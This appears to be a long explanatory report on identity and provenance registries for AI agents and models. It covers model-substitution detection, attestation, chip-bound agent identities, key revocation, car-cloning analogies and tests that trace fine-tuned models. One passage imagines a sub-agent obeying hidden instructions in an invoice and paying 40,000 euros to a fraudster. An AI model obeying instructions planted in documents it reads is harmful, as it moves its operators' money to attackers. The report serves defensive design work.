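Nobody could tell from the hashes that the three files are related, or that the weight changed by 1 in one case and by 2 in the other. Real models have billions of weights, but changing one still changes the hash completely. Developers often compress models by storing each weight less precisely, which makes them cheaper to run. If B publishes full and compressed versions of its model, the registry needs a hash for each.

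A hash can also be too strict. If C saves B's model in a different file format, the hash changes even though the weights are the same. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove that C did anything wrong, but it is a reason to ask C what changed.

The larger problem is that the bank, and often C, can't see the file. Suppose B hosts the model and C's product requests it by name, say "ledger-model". B could send some of these requests to a compressed version when its machines are busy, or replace the model overnight. The name in C's settings would stay the same, and the hash in the registry would still match the file B registered, but B would be running a different file.

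### Can a customer tell which model a remote service runs?

One option is to compare the agent's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. This is difficult because language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question.

*Model Equality Testing*, a 2024 paper by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, describes a statistical test for this. The researchers sent the same prompts several times to a service and to a trusted copy of the model, then tested whether the two sets of answers were likely to have come from the same model. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of about 77% across a range of alterations.

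They then tried it on commercial services offering four of Meta's open-weight Llama models in the summer of 2024. In 11 of the 31 combinations of service and model they tested, the answers differed from those of the weights Meta had published. A service might have compressed a model to save money or made a mistake in setting it up, so the differences don't prove cheating. But a customer who relied on the model's name would not have known about them.

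The test needs a trusted copy of the model. C could use it to check a service that hosts A's model, because A publishes the weights. C couldn't check B's model this way unless B provided a copy or a set of reliable answers.

A dishonest service could also make detection harder by substituting a cheaper model for only some requests, chosen at random. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Will Cai and colleagues found that tests based only on text were weak against subtle changes like this. The probabilities a model assigns to each possible word are better evidence, but many services don't reveal them. The paper also discusses secure hardware as a possible solution.

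In attestation, a security chip or protected processor hashes the software as the machine loads it, then signs the hash along with a random number from whoever is checking. The random number prevents the machine from replaying an old answer. If the hash matches the one in the registry, C can be fairly confident that B's machine loaded the registered model.

B has to agree to this and use suitable hardware. The attestation also has to come from the right machine. If C's agent runs at D but calls a model at B, an attestation from D would cover C's code and reveal nothing about the model. (Recognising a model without anyone's cooperation is a different problem, and a harder one.)

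### An identity tied to a chip

Christopher Drake, who runs the registration service 1id.com, uses hardware for another purpose, to make identities hard to copy and expensive to mass-produce. His *Agent Identity Registry System* (2026) describes a registry modelled on the one for domain names. One operator would keep the records, and competing companies called registrars would enrol agents.

The strongest form of enrolment uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in many computers. It works roughly like this:

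1. The registrar checks a certificate from the chip's manufacturer for a key that belongs to that chip.
2. The registrar encrypts a random secret so that only this chip can read it.
3. The chip creates a second key for signing, and uses the secret to prove that both keys are in the same chip.
4. The registry checks that the chip doesn't already belong to another identity.
5. The registry creates a record with a permanent identifier made of 20 random consonants.

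Agents without such a chip can enrol at a lower level:

| Level | Location of the key | Does each new identity need another device? |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | TPM in a physical computer | Yes |
| Portable | Smart card or USB security key | Yes |
| Enclave | Protected area of a processor | No |
| Virtual | Software version of a TPM, or a cloud company's key service | No |
| Declared | Ordinary software | No |

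At the top two levels, somebody who wanted 15,000 identities would need about 15,000 devices, whereas a few hundred transactions were enough on Ethereum. But C rents its machines from D, so C's agent would probably enrol at the virtual level, where a cloud company can create as many keys as it likes. All six copies would probably also share one identity, because Drake's registry is for lasting agents rather than every running copy.

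The record contains the agent's identifier, the date of enrolment, the current registrar, whether the agent is still operating, and every key and device it has used. It can also include a readable name. Drake forbids the registry to add the operator's contact details or the agent's abilities, but registrars may keep that information separately. The record is also no guarantee of the agent's model or behaviour. The bank could use it to confirm that it was dealing with the same agent as last month, but not to find out whom to call about the 40,000 euros.

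For individual requests, Drake's rules are stricter than Web Bot Auth's minimum. The agent's signature must cover the full web address and the content, and by default it is valid for about a minute. If C's agent used this method, the bank could show that the holder of the agent's key had signed an order for 40,000 euros to that account.

The proposal has no official standing, because it is an individual Internet-Draft that no IETF group has adopted. Drake runs all three services listed as using it, and they are still in alpha or beta. The full TPM procedure had been tried on only four chips by October 2026, and Drake's registrar was still using an earlier method.

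In April, Drake hoped to make the design an internet standard. Several registries would have run separate sections, including one for government systems and another for connected devices, and companies could have run their own. The version of 27 October is labelled experimental and allows only one registry for real identities, because otherwise somebody could use the same chip to get an identity from each registry. Having a single registry makes the limit on identities more credible, but it makes everyone dependent on one operator. Drake proposes keeping a protected copy of the data so that another operator could take over.

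The October version also requires an agent to prove that it holds the matching key each time it uses a login token, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. The April plan was to issue ordinary login tokens that websites could accept without new software.

### How fast must a cancelled record stop working?

Companies need to replace keys routinely and cancel stolen ones quickly. Web Bot Auth handles routine replacement well. C adds a new key to its file, keeps the old one there for a while and then removes it. The address stays the same, so websites still recognise C.

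It has no proper way to cancel a key, though. C can delete a stolen key from its file, but a website that has stored the file may go on accepting the key until its copy expires, which could take 24 hours in Meunier and Major's example. C has no way to alert the websites sooner, and may not know which ones have a copy.

Drake suggests tokens that last about five minutes. An agent needs an active key to get a new token, so cancelling a key should take effect within minutes. A bank that can't accept that delay could require a fresh signature from the hardware.

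The acceptable delay depends on how fast an agent can spend. Suppose a thief with a stolen key can send one payment of 10,000 euros every minute:

| Time until the key stops working | Possible loss without a total limit | Possible loss with a total limit of 100,000 euros |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50,000 euros | 50,000 euros |
| 1 hour | 600,000 euros | 100,000 euros |
| 24 hours | 14.4 million euros | 100,000 euros |

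A registry could set the time allowed for cancellation by dividing the largest acceptable loss by the amount an agent can spend per minute. If the bank would accept a loss of 50,000 euros and the agent can spend 10,000 euros per minute, cancellation has to take effect within five minutes. An agent that only reads public web pages could reasonably be allowed a day. A limit on total spending still caps the loss if nobody notices the theft until the next morning.

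In Drake's system, only someone with an active key for an identity can disable its keys or retire it. Neither the registry nor a registrar can do so as a punishment. This protects agents from a hostile or careless registrar, but it is a serious weakness if the operator is causing harm. The bank could refuse to deal with the agent, but it couldn't get the agent's keys cancelled for everyone else. If C lost its only enrolled device, it could never regain control of the identity.

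It would be better to let the registry suspend a record for a stated reason, with a right of appeal. A suspension should apply as narrowly as possible, which is hard if all 1,000 of C's customers depend on one key.

Cancelling a key shouldn't erase it from the record. If the supplier complains three weeks after the payment, an investigator will need the old public key to check the signature on the order. Under Web Bot Auth, C should have removed the key from its file once the key expired. The registry should therefore keep old public keys, with the dates they were valid and the reason each one ended. If a thief obtained the key on 10 March, the investigator should treat a signature made on 12 March very differently from one made on 8 March.

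### A verified agent can still do harm

Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, objects that the identity systems now being built for agents will show a website who is visiting, but not whether to let them in. DataDome, which sells software for detecting suspicious behaviour, gives the example of a verified agent that buys up a shop's stock before human customers can get any. DataDome has an obvious interest in this argument, but the example is sound, because the agent could sign every request correctly while doing this.

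Meunier and Major accept that a valid signature doesn't show whether an agent is harmless. The working group's charter leaves out bots' intentions and reputations. Drake acknowledges that malicious software on an agent's machine may be able to use the agent's key without copying it.

The wrong payment could pass all four checks. Suppose the fourth sub-agent read an invoice with hidden instructions and sent 40,000 euros to a fraudster. The signature would be valid because C's agent did send the order. The hash would match because nobody had changed the model. The attestation would be accurate because D's machine had loaded the right software, and the auditor may have tested that version thoroughly the month before.

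A registry can't detect the fraudster's intentions. The bank could still use it to check E's limits and the product's past incidents before paying, and to find someone who can stop the agent afterward.

Records of past incidents are useful only if operators can't easily avoid being linked to them. Under Web Bot Auth, an operator whom websites have blocked can start again at a new address, which Meunier and Major don't try to prevent. A registry that linked each address to a company number would at least force the operator to set up a new company too.

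None of this would have helped with a first offence that stayed within E's limits. If the invoice had been for 9,000 euros and the fraudster's account had been on E's list of approved suppliers, the record would have given the bank no reason to refuse. To catch that payment, somebody would have had to notice that the supplier's account number had changed and phone the supplier to ask why.

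## What happens when an agent or its identifier is copied?

If somebody copies C's bookkeeping agent together with its secret key, two programs can produce the same signature, and the bank can't tell which one it is dealing with. Car registries have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because thieves sell stolen cars under the identities of legitimate ones.

### Number, plate and title

A car has a vehicle identification number (VIN), a licence plate and a title. The VIN stays with the car for life. The plate is for quick recognition. A police officer can read it from a moving car, while the characters of a VIN may be only 4 millimetres high. The title is a state document showing who owns the car. For an agent, the registry's identifier would correspond to the VIN, the name the agent gives in a web request to the plate, and the operator field to the title.

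NHTSA (2016), the American road-safety regulator, requires every VIN to have 17 characters, partly to make recalls more accurate. No two vehicles built in the 60 years from the 1980 model year may share one. The invented number 1M8GDM9AXKP042788 would belong to a bus:

| Characters | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1M8 | Motor Coach Industries, United States |
| GDM9A | Features such as the model, engine and brakes, in the maker's own code |
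| X | Check digit |
| K | Model year 1989 or 2019 |
| P | Factory in Pembina, North Dakota |
| 042788 | Serial number |

The codes for the maker and year come from Motor Coach Industries' *MCI Coach VIN Decoder List*, and the factory code comes from CPTDB's *Motor Coach Industries 1982 VINs*, a page on a transit enthusiasts' wiki. The year is ambiguous because year codes repeat every 30 years. On cars, the seventh character shows which 30-year cycle applies, but that rule doesn't cover buses, so somebody would have to look up the record.

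The check digit works much like the one in a company's LEI:

1. Replace each letter with a set value. For example, M becomes 4 and G becomes 7.
2. Multiply each value by the weight for its position. The weights are 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 10 for the first eight characters, and 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 for the last eight.
3. Add the results. The first eight characters give 8 + 28 + 48 + 35 + 16 + 12 + 18 + 10 = 175, and the last eight give 18 + 56 + 0 + 24 + 10 + 28 + 24 + 16 = 176. The total is 351.
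4. Divide by 11. The remainder is 10, which the standard writes as X.

If a clerk typed the final 8 as a 9, the total would be 353 and the remainder 1, so a computer would reject the number. But a thief who copies the whole number also copies the X, so the clone passes the check.

### How a car gets a false history

*It's Not a Feat of Science*, from the American insurance-crime bureau NICB, describes the usual method of cloning a car. A thief copies the vehicle identification number (VIN) of a legally owned car in a car park or dealership, steals a similar car, and replaces its VIN tag with a counterfeit. In August 2026, Jamaican police advised motorists to inspect cars they had left unattended for long periods, because criminals might have used the cars' identification details for cloning (Jamaica Gleaner, *JCF cautions motorists about vehicle cloning risk*, 2026).

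Looking up a copied VIN doesn't protect the buyer, because the lookup returns the legitimate car's clean record. A fraud podcast from AARP, an American organisation for older people, described the case of John Turco, who checked three VIN sites before buying a truck and got good results from all of them. Police later surrounded him because another truck had the same VIN, and they told him that one of the two was bad.

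A damaged car can also lose part of its recorded history. American states put labels called brands, such as "salvage" or "flood", on the titles of some vehicles. If the owner of a flooded car retitles it in a state that doesn't check with the states that titled it before, the new title may leave out the brand. This is known as title washing. The US Department of Justice's *National Motor Vehicle Title Information System (NMVTIS)* (2009) cites a count by the data company Experian of more than 185,000 such titles in the first half of 2008.

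### Linking the states

Congress ordered a national system in 1992 to close these gaps. When somebody applies for a title in a new state, that state looks up the VIN in a central index to find which state issued the last title. It then requests the details from the old state and compares them with the paper title. After the new state issues its title, the system notifies the old state, which can deactivate its own. Insurers, junk yards and salvage yards must also report the written-off and scrapped vehicles they acquire.

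A registry of agents could use this design. A central index would only need to show which registry or company holds the full record for an identifier.

It took a long time to get every state to join. In early 2009, 13 states participated fully. The system now covers all American title data and 51 jurisdictions, including Washington, DC, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *For States*. It held 680 million current title records and 219 million brand records in 2024. Running and modernising it cost $11.7 million that year, or less than two cents per current title, according to AAMVA's *National Motor Vehicle Title Information System 2024 Annual Report*. (AAMVA, the association of American vehicle administrators, operates the system.)

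States reported very different results for the year to September 2024:

| State | Possible clones | Missing brands restored |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | 40 | 275 |
| Indiana | 2,685 | 55,819 |
| Massachusetts | None reported | 119 |
| Michigan | More than 10 | More than 150 |
| Texas | None reported | 23,761 |
| Wisconsin | 5 | No figure |

Indiana thinks its "clones" are more likely to be data-entry errors. Most of the Texas cases weren't fraud either. In 18,916 of them (80%), a clerk failed to copy the brand printed on the old document. Many apparent impostors in a registry of agents will probably be data-entry errors too.

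A match also doesn't oblige anyone to act. States must check the system before they title a vehicle from elsewhere, but federal law doesn't require them to do anything about the insurance or salvage history they find.

### Did the database reduce theft?

The evidence that it did is weak. The Department of Justice cited one state that reported a 17% fall in thefts and another that caught a ring responsible for cloning more than 250 cars, but it didn't compare these states with others. Some commenters on the rule had asked for quantitative proof.

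GAO, Congress's audit office, recommended a cost-benefit analysis in *National Motor Vehicle Title Information System* (1999) to determine whether the system deserved more federal money. *National Motor Vehicle Title Information System Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Dukovich, Cooper and colleagues, 2001) projected benefits of $4 billion to $11 billion a year, according to the Department of Justice. The projection assumed that every state took part and that the system worked perfectly.

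Meanwhile, car theft was falling across the country for another reason. In *The great American car crime decline*, Farrell (2025) found that the American theft rate fell 80% between 1990 and 2020, and credited electronic immobilisers, which prevent an engine from starting unless the key transmits the right code. Thefts of cars with immobilisers fell 80% relative to a matched group. A 17% fall in one state could easily be part of the same decline.

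An immobiliser is a kind of credential, while the title database is a registry. If Farrell is right, immobilisers accounted for most of the theft prevention. The database still helps the states restore lost brands and find some stolen cars, which is closer to what a registry of agents would be for.

### New engines and rebuilt cars

A company that alters a new vehicle has to keep the VIN that the original manufacturer assigned. An owner who later replaces the engine also keeps the VIN, so its engine-type code may describe an engine that is no longer in the car.

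An agent's identifier therefore shouldn't contain the name of its model, which C may change several times a year.

Rebuilt cars also keep their numbers, but their history stays on record. A car with a salvage brand must meet the state's repair and inspection requirements before it can return to the road, and may then get a "rebuilt" brand. Under one state law that AAMVA describes, the inspection covers the car, its title, an affidavit from the rebuilder, receipts for major parts and, if available, a photograph from before the repairs.

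Something similar would suit an agent that has caused serious harm. If C repaired its payment tool after the loss of the 40,000 euros, the record could list the incident, the version that fixed the tool and who tested the fix. A customer could then decide whether to trust the repair.

### Why copying an agent is different

Someone who clones a car still needs a second car, usually a stolen one whose owner will notice the theft. C's agent is a set of files, and a fraudster with access to the right machine at D could copy them in seconds at almost no cost. The original would keep working, and C might not notice. If the files included the secret key, the fraudster would have the equivalent of the car, its VIN tag and a working immobiliser key.

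It is also harder to tell which copy of an agent is genuine than which vehicle is. Michigan started more than 20 VIN inspections in the year to September 2024, and about half revealed a cloned or retagged vehicle. An inspector can look for a counterfeit tag on a vehicle, but two copies of a file are identical, so inspecting them could not show which came first. The bank needs to know which copy C and E have authorised.

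Most copies of agents are legitimate, so a registry can't treat every duplicate as illegitimate. A legitimate copy does the same job for the same principal. A fork starts as a copy but develops separately, often under another operator. An impostor uses another agent's identity without permission.

| Field | Honest copy | Fork | Impostor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The first agent starts five copies for the March invoices | Company G licenses C's code and adds a payroll tool | A fraudster copies sub-agent four and its key |
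| Parent record | The first agent | C's product, with the version and date of the split | Missing or false |
| Permitted copies | Six at a time for E | A separate limit for each of G's customers | A seventh copy for E is a warning |
| Keys | One per copy | New keys that G controls | C cancels the stolen key only |
| Time and place of use | Start, expiry and host | G's own hosts, from the date of the split | Use at another time or place is a warning |
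| Retirement date | When the batch is finished | Separate dates for C's product and G's | The bank refuses any later use |

### Honest copies

The limit on copies should be set for each customer separately. C has 1,000 customers with six copies each, so a limit of 6,000 for the whole product wouldn't reveal that E suddenly had seven.

C's control system can best enforce the limit because it issues the keys. The bank can count only the copies that contact it. If three copies paid through one bank and four through another, neither bank would see more than four.

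Counting also depends on knowing when a copy has stopped. If sub-agent two crashes without reporting it, C's system may still count all six places as taken and not start a replacement. The vehicle database has a similar weakness. In 2024, 38% of the records from insurers, junk yards and salvage yards had no final outcome, such as "crushed" or "sold". C could give each copy a key that expires after an hour unless the copy renews it, so that a crashed copy would block its place for an hour at most.

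The limit should also allow a little overlap. When C installs an update, it may start the new copy before stopping the old one, and E would have seven legitimate copies for a few minutes.

### Forks

On the day G copies C's agent, the two agents are the same. Six months later, C may have fixed a flaw that G hasn't noticed, and G's agent can change salaries, which C's can't. An incident from before the split should appear in the history of both agents. A later incident may concern only G's agent, unless the cause is in code they still share. G's record therefore needs to include C's name and the exact version that G copied.

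A registry should distinguish an agent that has moved to a new operator from one that a new operator has copied. Ohio can deactivate a car's title when the car moves to Texas because there is only one car, but C's record has to stay active when G copies C's agent. A registry that followed the vehicle system might retire C's record by mistake.

G could also hide the agent's history, as title washing hides a vehicle's, by registering it as a new product with no parent. The Department of Justice argued that full participation would end the common form of title washing, because every vehicle title has to go through a state. Software, however, can run without going through a registry. Even a registry perfectly linked to every other registry would not reveal the omission if G never mentioned C.

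### Impostors

A fraudster who copies only an agent's identifier cannot sign orders as that agent, so a bank that requires a signature can reject his orders. If he also copies the agent's signing key, his orders will pass the bank's check.

Separate keys limit the damage, because C could cancel sub-agent four's key and leave the other five copies running. The bank would also know which orders to examine. Keeping each key in hardware would make it harder to copy.

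### Catching two users of one identity

If cameras photograph the same plate number in two cities 500 kilometres apart within an hour, at least one of the plates is probably false. Distance is weaker evidence of copying for software, because C could pause sub-agent four in Frankfurt and resume it in Dublin a few seconds later, or the agent could use a remote browser in another country. An unexpected location is a reason to check with C, but it doesn't prove there are two agents.

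Numbering the orders gives better evidence. Suppose each copy counts its payment orders, and its signature covers the count:

1. By 10:00, sub-agent four has sent 57 orders.
2. A fraudster copies it, including its key and its count.
3. At 10:02 the fraudster's copy sends order 58, for 9,000 euros.
4. At 10:05 the real sub-agent sends its own order 58, to a different supplier.

The bank now has two different orders with the same number and valid signatures. Sub-agent four shouldn't produce both. A network fault might cause it to send one order twice, but then the two orders would be identical.

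The bank still wouldn't know which order was false. The repeated number might also have an innocent explanation, because if C had restored sub-agent four from a backup made after order 50, the restored copy would use number 51 again. The bank should therefore hold payments from that copy and call C before treating it as an impostor. It also has to act quickly, because the 9,000 euros may already have gone by 10:05 unless the bank waits a few minutes before completing payments to new accounts.

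Sometimes there is no collision to detect:

- The fraudster may use the copied agent at another bank. Each bank would see a normal series of orders, and they would have to compare logs to find the duplicate.
- He may take control of the real sub-agent without copying it, in which case only one agent is sending orders.
- The original may have stopped. E's agent runs once a month, so a fraudster who copied a long-lived key on 2 April might use it for four weeks before the real agent appeared again.

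The identifiers of stopped agents may be especially attractive to impostors. Car thieves like to use the VINs of wrecked vehicles whose titles don't mention the damage, and according to the Department of Justice this can more than quadruple their profits. The wrecked car is also off the road, so nobody will spot two cars with the same VIN. In the year to September 2024, Connecticut identified 704 vehicles that somebody had reported as junk before the state issued a new title. Texas found 166 cases in which junked vehicles had already received new titles.

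That makes the retirement date one of the most useful fields in the record, since it works even when there is no original left to conflict with the copy. C can't be sure that it has deleted every backup of an agent, but it can give sub-agent four's key an expiry time and mark the copy as retired when its batch is done. A bank that checked the record would then refuse an order from sub-agent four on 3 April, even if the signature was valid.

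## Can a fine-tuned model be traced to its registered original?

When developer B fine-tunes developer A's model, the hash changes completely, so an investigator can trace B's record to A's only if B names A's model or somebody proves the connection. Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Developers uploading a model there can fill in a "base model" field, but it is optional and nobody verifies it.

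### What developers declare

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used this field to draw family trees of the 1.86 million models then on the site. They downloaded every model's metadata, linked each model to any parent listed there, and compared the traits of parents and children. One tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 146 descendants over five generations. Some lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations.

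The trees show only the links that developers declared. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1,922,385 models on the site, of which 568,496 (29.6%) had a declared base model. An earlier analysis of 63,000 models, cited in *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025), found almost the same share, 30.2%. Some of the other 70% were trained from scratch and have no base model, but an empty field doesn't distinguish them from models whose developers left the base model out.

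Tracing a fine-tuned model to its original may take more than one correct declaration, because each step between them needs its own. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of downloads go to models at least two steps removed from an original.

A model's licence does not reliably show which model it was fine-tuned from. Laufer and colleagues found that parent and child had different licences in 15% of 320,065 declared links, and most of the changes went from restrictive terms to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a modified model to include a copy of the agreement. When a child of a Gemma model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which requires a copy of the Gemma agreement. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) counted more models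 without licence information (188,976) than with it (128,157).

A parent's model card, the page that describes a model, is also about twice as long as its child's on average, and about 30% of derived models have cards with text suggesting that software wrote them. An investigator who wants to know how B changed A's model may therefore find less about B's version than about the original. Comparing descriptions wouldn't reliably identify the parent, because two models fine-tuned from the same parent tend to have metadata more like each other's than like the parent's.

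### Comparing the weights

A model's weights start as random numbers, which training then adjusts. If two labs each train a model from scratch, their starting numbers are unrelated. A fine-tuned model, however, starts from the original's finished weights, and fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly.

Newer tests build on two methods from 2024. HuRef treats a model's weights as one long list of coordinates and relies on the finding that fine-tuning barely changes their overall direction. REEF compares what happens inside two models when they process the same text. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) use HuRef's comparison in their tool. They consider REEF the most robust of the published methods, but it requires running both models.

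*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) added a statistical guarantee. Its null hypothesis, the assumption the test can reject, is that the two models started from independent random numbers. The test relies on the arbitrary order of the thousands of units in each layer of a model. For each unit in B's model, it finds the most similar unit in A's. If B started from A's model, each unit should match the one in the same position. If the models are unrelated, the matches will be in random order. The test then calculates a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least this orderly by chance.

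The guarantee holds whatever data the developers used, provided the model's training treated all the units in a layer alike, as ordinary methods do. Zhu and colleagues tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design. It detected all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to store. One of the models, Llemma, descends from Meta's Llama 2 but had been trained on another 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. The researchers also trained two models on the same data, starting from different random numbers, and the test correctly found no relationship.

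This version needs two models of the same shape. A second version can compare models of different shapes, though without the exact guarantee. It identified which layers Meta kept from Llama 3.1 8B when making the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

Neither version can tell a parent model from a sibling. If B and another company both fine-tuned A's model, their two models would match both A's model and each other. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tries to infer which model came from which using the changes made at each stage of fine-tuning, without the owner's help. Registration dates would often settle the question more simply, as long as developers register their models promptly.

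### Merged and compressed models

Some models have several parents. In merging, a developer combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. Bin Adil and Aamir found that they could work out the recipe from small samples of the weights:

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ, where α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ = 1

Here y is the sample from the merged model, each x is the sample from a possible parent at the same positions, and each α is that parent's share. A computer searches for the shares that minimize the error. For Monarch-7B, it estimated shares of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, compared with the 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 its developer had published.

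The answer depends on having the right candidate parents. When another model's true parent was missing from the list, the calculation gave a grandparent a share of 0.44. A registry should therefore let developers list several parents, each with its share.

Compressed models are often easy to match to their originals. A copy of Mistral 7B with most weights stored in about four bits had a similarity of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. With compression that heavy, though, the method can't distinguish a compressed copy from a lightly fine-tuned one.

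Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that might take up 15 gigabytes. In their main benchmark it identified the correct parent for all 13 models and made no false matches in 107 unrelated pairs. The benchmark is small, and a tool that wrongly matches almost 3% of unrelated pairs could still make no errors in 107 tries.

### A test that needs only answers

If B hosts its model and keeps the weights private, an outsider can only send it text and look at the replies. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a test for this situation. It asks whether B's model agrees with A's more often than with unrelated models:

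1. **Choose the controls.** The tester picks several models that do similar work but that B can't have used. For each one, the null hypothesis is that B's model agrees with A's model no more often than with this control.
2. **Choose the prompts.** The tester picks T random snippets of text that are hard to continue. "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost any model would add "be".
3. **Count the matches.** Every model continues every snippet by one token. The agreement between A's model and B's is μ = (number of snippets they continue in the same way) ÷ T. The tester calculates the same figure, μᵢ, for each control and B's model.
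4. **Compare the rates.** A standard test for two proportions gives z = (μ − μᵢ) ÷ √(2p(1 − p) ÷ T), where p is the average of μ and μᵢ. A larger z means a smaller p-value.
5. **Correct for repeated testing.** More comparisons mean more chances of a fluke. With three controls and an overall limit of 5%, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05 ÷ 3, the next at most 0.05 ÷ 2, and the largest at most 0.05. The tester declares a match only if all three pass.

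Suppose the tester uses 1,000 snippets, and A's model agrees with B's on 52% of them:

| Control | Agreement with B's model | z | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 35% | 7.67 | Below 0.0000001 | 0.017 |
| Model Y | 40% | 5.38 | Below 0.0000001 | 0.025 |
| Model Z | 48% | 1.79 | 0.037 | 0.05 |

All three pass, so the tester would conclude that B's model descends from A's. If model Z had agreed on 49%, its p-value would have been about 0.09, and the tester could not have drawn that conclusion.

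The 5% limit covers only chance in the choice of snippets, not a bad choice of controls. If B's model is for bookkeeping and the controls are all general chatbots, A's model might stand out merely because it is also good at bookkeeping.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with up to 4 billion weights each. With 3,000 snippets, 90% to 95% of the matches it declared were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the derived models. More snippets helped it find more descendants but also produced more false matches, because it began to pick up similarities unrelated to descent. The results also depended heavily on the choice of controls. With only four chosen at random, fewer than 10% of the declared matches were correct in the more varied of the two benchmarks. A registry could help because it would have plenty of unrelated models to use as controls.

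### A harder benchmark

Nikolić and colleagues' test did much worse in *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026), which collected 56 models in seven family groups, including fine-tuned, merged and compressed ones, and tested 770 pairs. With the threshold set so that at most 1% of unrelated pairs matched, the test found only 19.4% of the related pairs.

Formatting was probably the main reason the older test performed poorly. Chat models usually wrap a user's message in extra text before processing it, whereas base models don't, and this can change the next token the model predicts. When Zhang and colleagues removed the wrapping from every model, the older test scored a random related pair of models above a random unrelated pair 98.8% of the time. With the wrapping, it did so only 55.6% of the time, little better than chance.

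Zhang and colleagues' own method checks whether a model repeats the original model's unusual mistakes. It starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and keeps 40 that the original gets wrong. For each one, the original must usually choose the same wrong answer when the options are reordered, and must prefer that answer by a clear margin. An unrelated model must seldom choose it. In one example, a fine-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 7B matched the original's answer on 39 of the 40 questions, and an unrelated model matched it on 10.

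This method found 87.8% of the related pairs at the same 1% limit. In a separate trial that varied the standing instructions, added retrieved documents and changed other settings, it found 93.5%. That is encouraging for tracing agents, because a product like C's adds its own instructions and documents to the model's input.

A 1% error rate is still too high for searching a large registry. If an investigator compared B's model with 1,000 unrelated originals, about ten would match by mistake. Checking a parent that B has already named is much safer. When Nikolić and colleagues gave their test a candidate parent in advance, nearly all the matches it found were correct.

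### The order of the training data

Similar answers can also come from similar training data. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that independently trained models can behave more alike than a model and its descendant. They avoid this problem by testing for the order in which A's model saw its training data, which an unrelated model couldn't have learned.

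Language models retain recent training examples better than early ones. The tester therefore takes a sample of A's training examples, measures the probability B's model assigns to each one, and checks whether examples that came later in A's training tend to get higher probabilities. If A shuffled its data at random, an unrelated model should not show this pattern, even if B trained it on the same texts. The null hypothesis is that B's model is independent of A's training run, and the p-value is exact.

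In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the Pythia and OLMo models, the p-value was about one in 100 million or lower in all but six cases. A version of the test can work from a few hundred tokens of published text, but A has to repeat the last part of its training several times with the data in a different order. A must also have kept a record of the original order. It may not want to share its training data with a tester.

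### Marks planted before release

A could also plant a secret in the model before publishing it. Instructional fingerprinting, a method from 2024, trains a model to give a particular reply to a secret prompt. If B's model gives the same reply, B probably started from A's. Some early fingerprints used strings of random tokens, which a company hosting the model could easily recognise and filter out. Earlier methods also generally couldn't add more than a few hundred fingerprints without making the model noticeably worse.

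In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) planted 24,576 marks in Llama 3.1 8B with little loss of quality. Each mark pairs a prompt that looks like an ordinary request with a secret reply. The reply begins with a sensible but uncommon word, picked at random from candidates just outside the model's most likely choices. The marks persisted through further training on a standard set of instructions better than those of earlier methods.

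The random choice also limits false matches. If a tester tries M marks and declares a match when more than m replies are correct, the chance of wrongly matching an unrelated model is at most:

exp(−(2 ÷ M) × (m − M ÷ k)²)

Nasery and colleagues used k = 3, so an unrelated model might give about 33 correct replies to 100 prompts by chance. Requiring at least 50 correct replies would limit the risk of a false match to about 0.4%, and requiring 60 would limit it to less than one in a million.

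The number of marks matters because each may work only once. To convince anyone else of a match, A may have to reveal the prompts it used, and other companies could then block them. With 24,576 marks and 100 per test, A could run 245 tests. A could also plant different marks in the copies it licenses to different companies, so that a match would show which company's copy was used. That wouldn't work for weights A publishes openly, because every download is identical.

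### Distillation and the limits of the tests

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. If B trained a new model from scratch on answers from A's model, the new model might inherit some of the faults of A's model without containing any of its weights. Zhu and colleagues count two such models as independent, and Bin Adil and Aamir say that no method that compares weights can detect distillation.

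Zhang and colleagues' benchmark includes distilled models, but it doesn't solve the problem of tracing them to their teachers. One of these models began as Mistral 7B and was then trained on a DeepSeek model's answers. The benchmark counts it as a relative of Mistral, so a correct match identifies Mistral and not the DeepSeek teacher.

| Method | What the tester needs | Models tested | After fine-tuning | After other changes |
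|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Both sets of weights | 21 in the main test | All 69 related pairs found | Finds layers kept in smaller models; treats distilled students as independent |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Samples of both sets of weights | 15 | 13 of 13 parents found, 0 of 107 false matches | Recovers merge shares and matches many compressed copies; can't detect distillation |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers from both models and the controls | More than 600 | 80% to 90% found, and 90% to 95% of matches correct | 19.4% found in the mixed 2026 benchmark |
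| Zhang and colleagues | The original's word probabilities and the suspect's answers | 56 | 87.8% found at 1% false matches, with all changes combined | Compression and merging included; distilled students traced to their starting model only |
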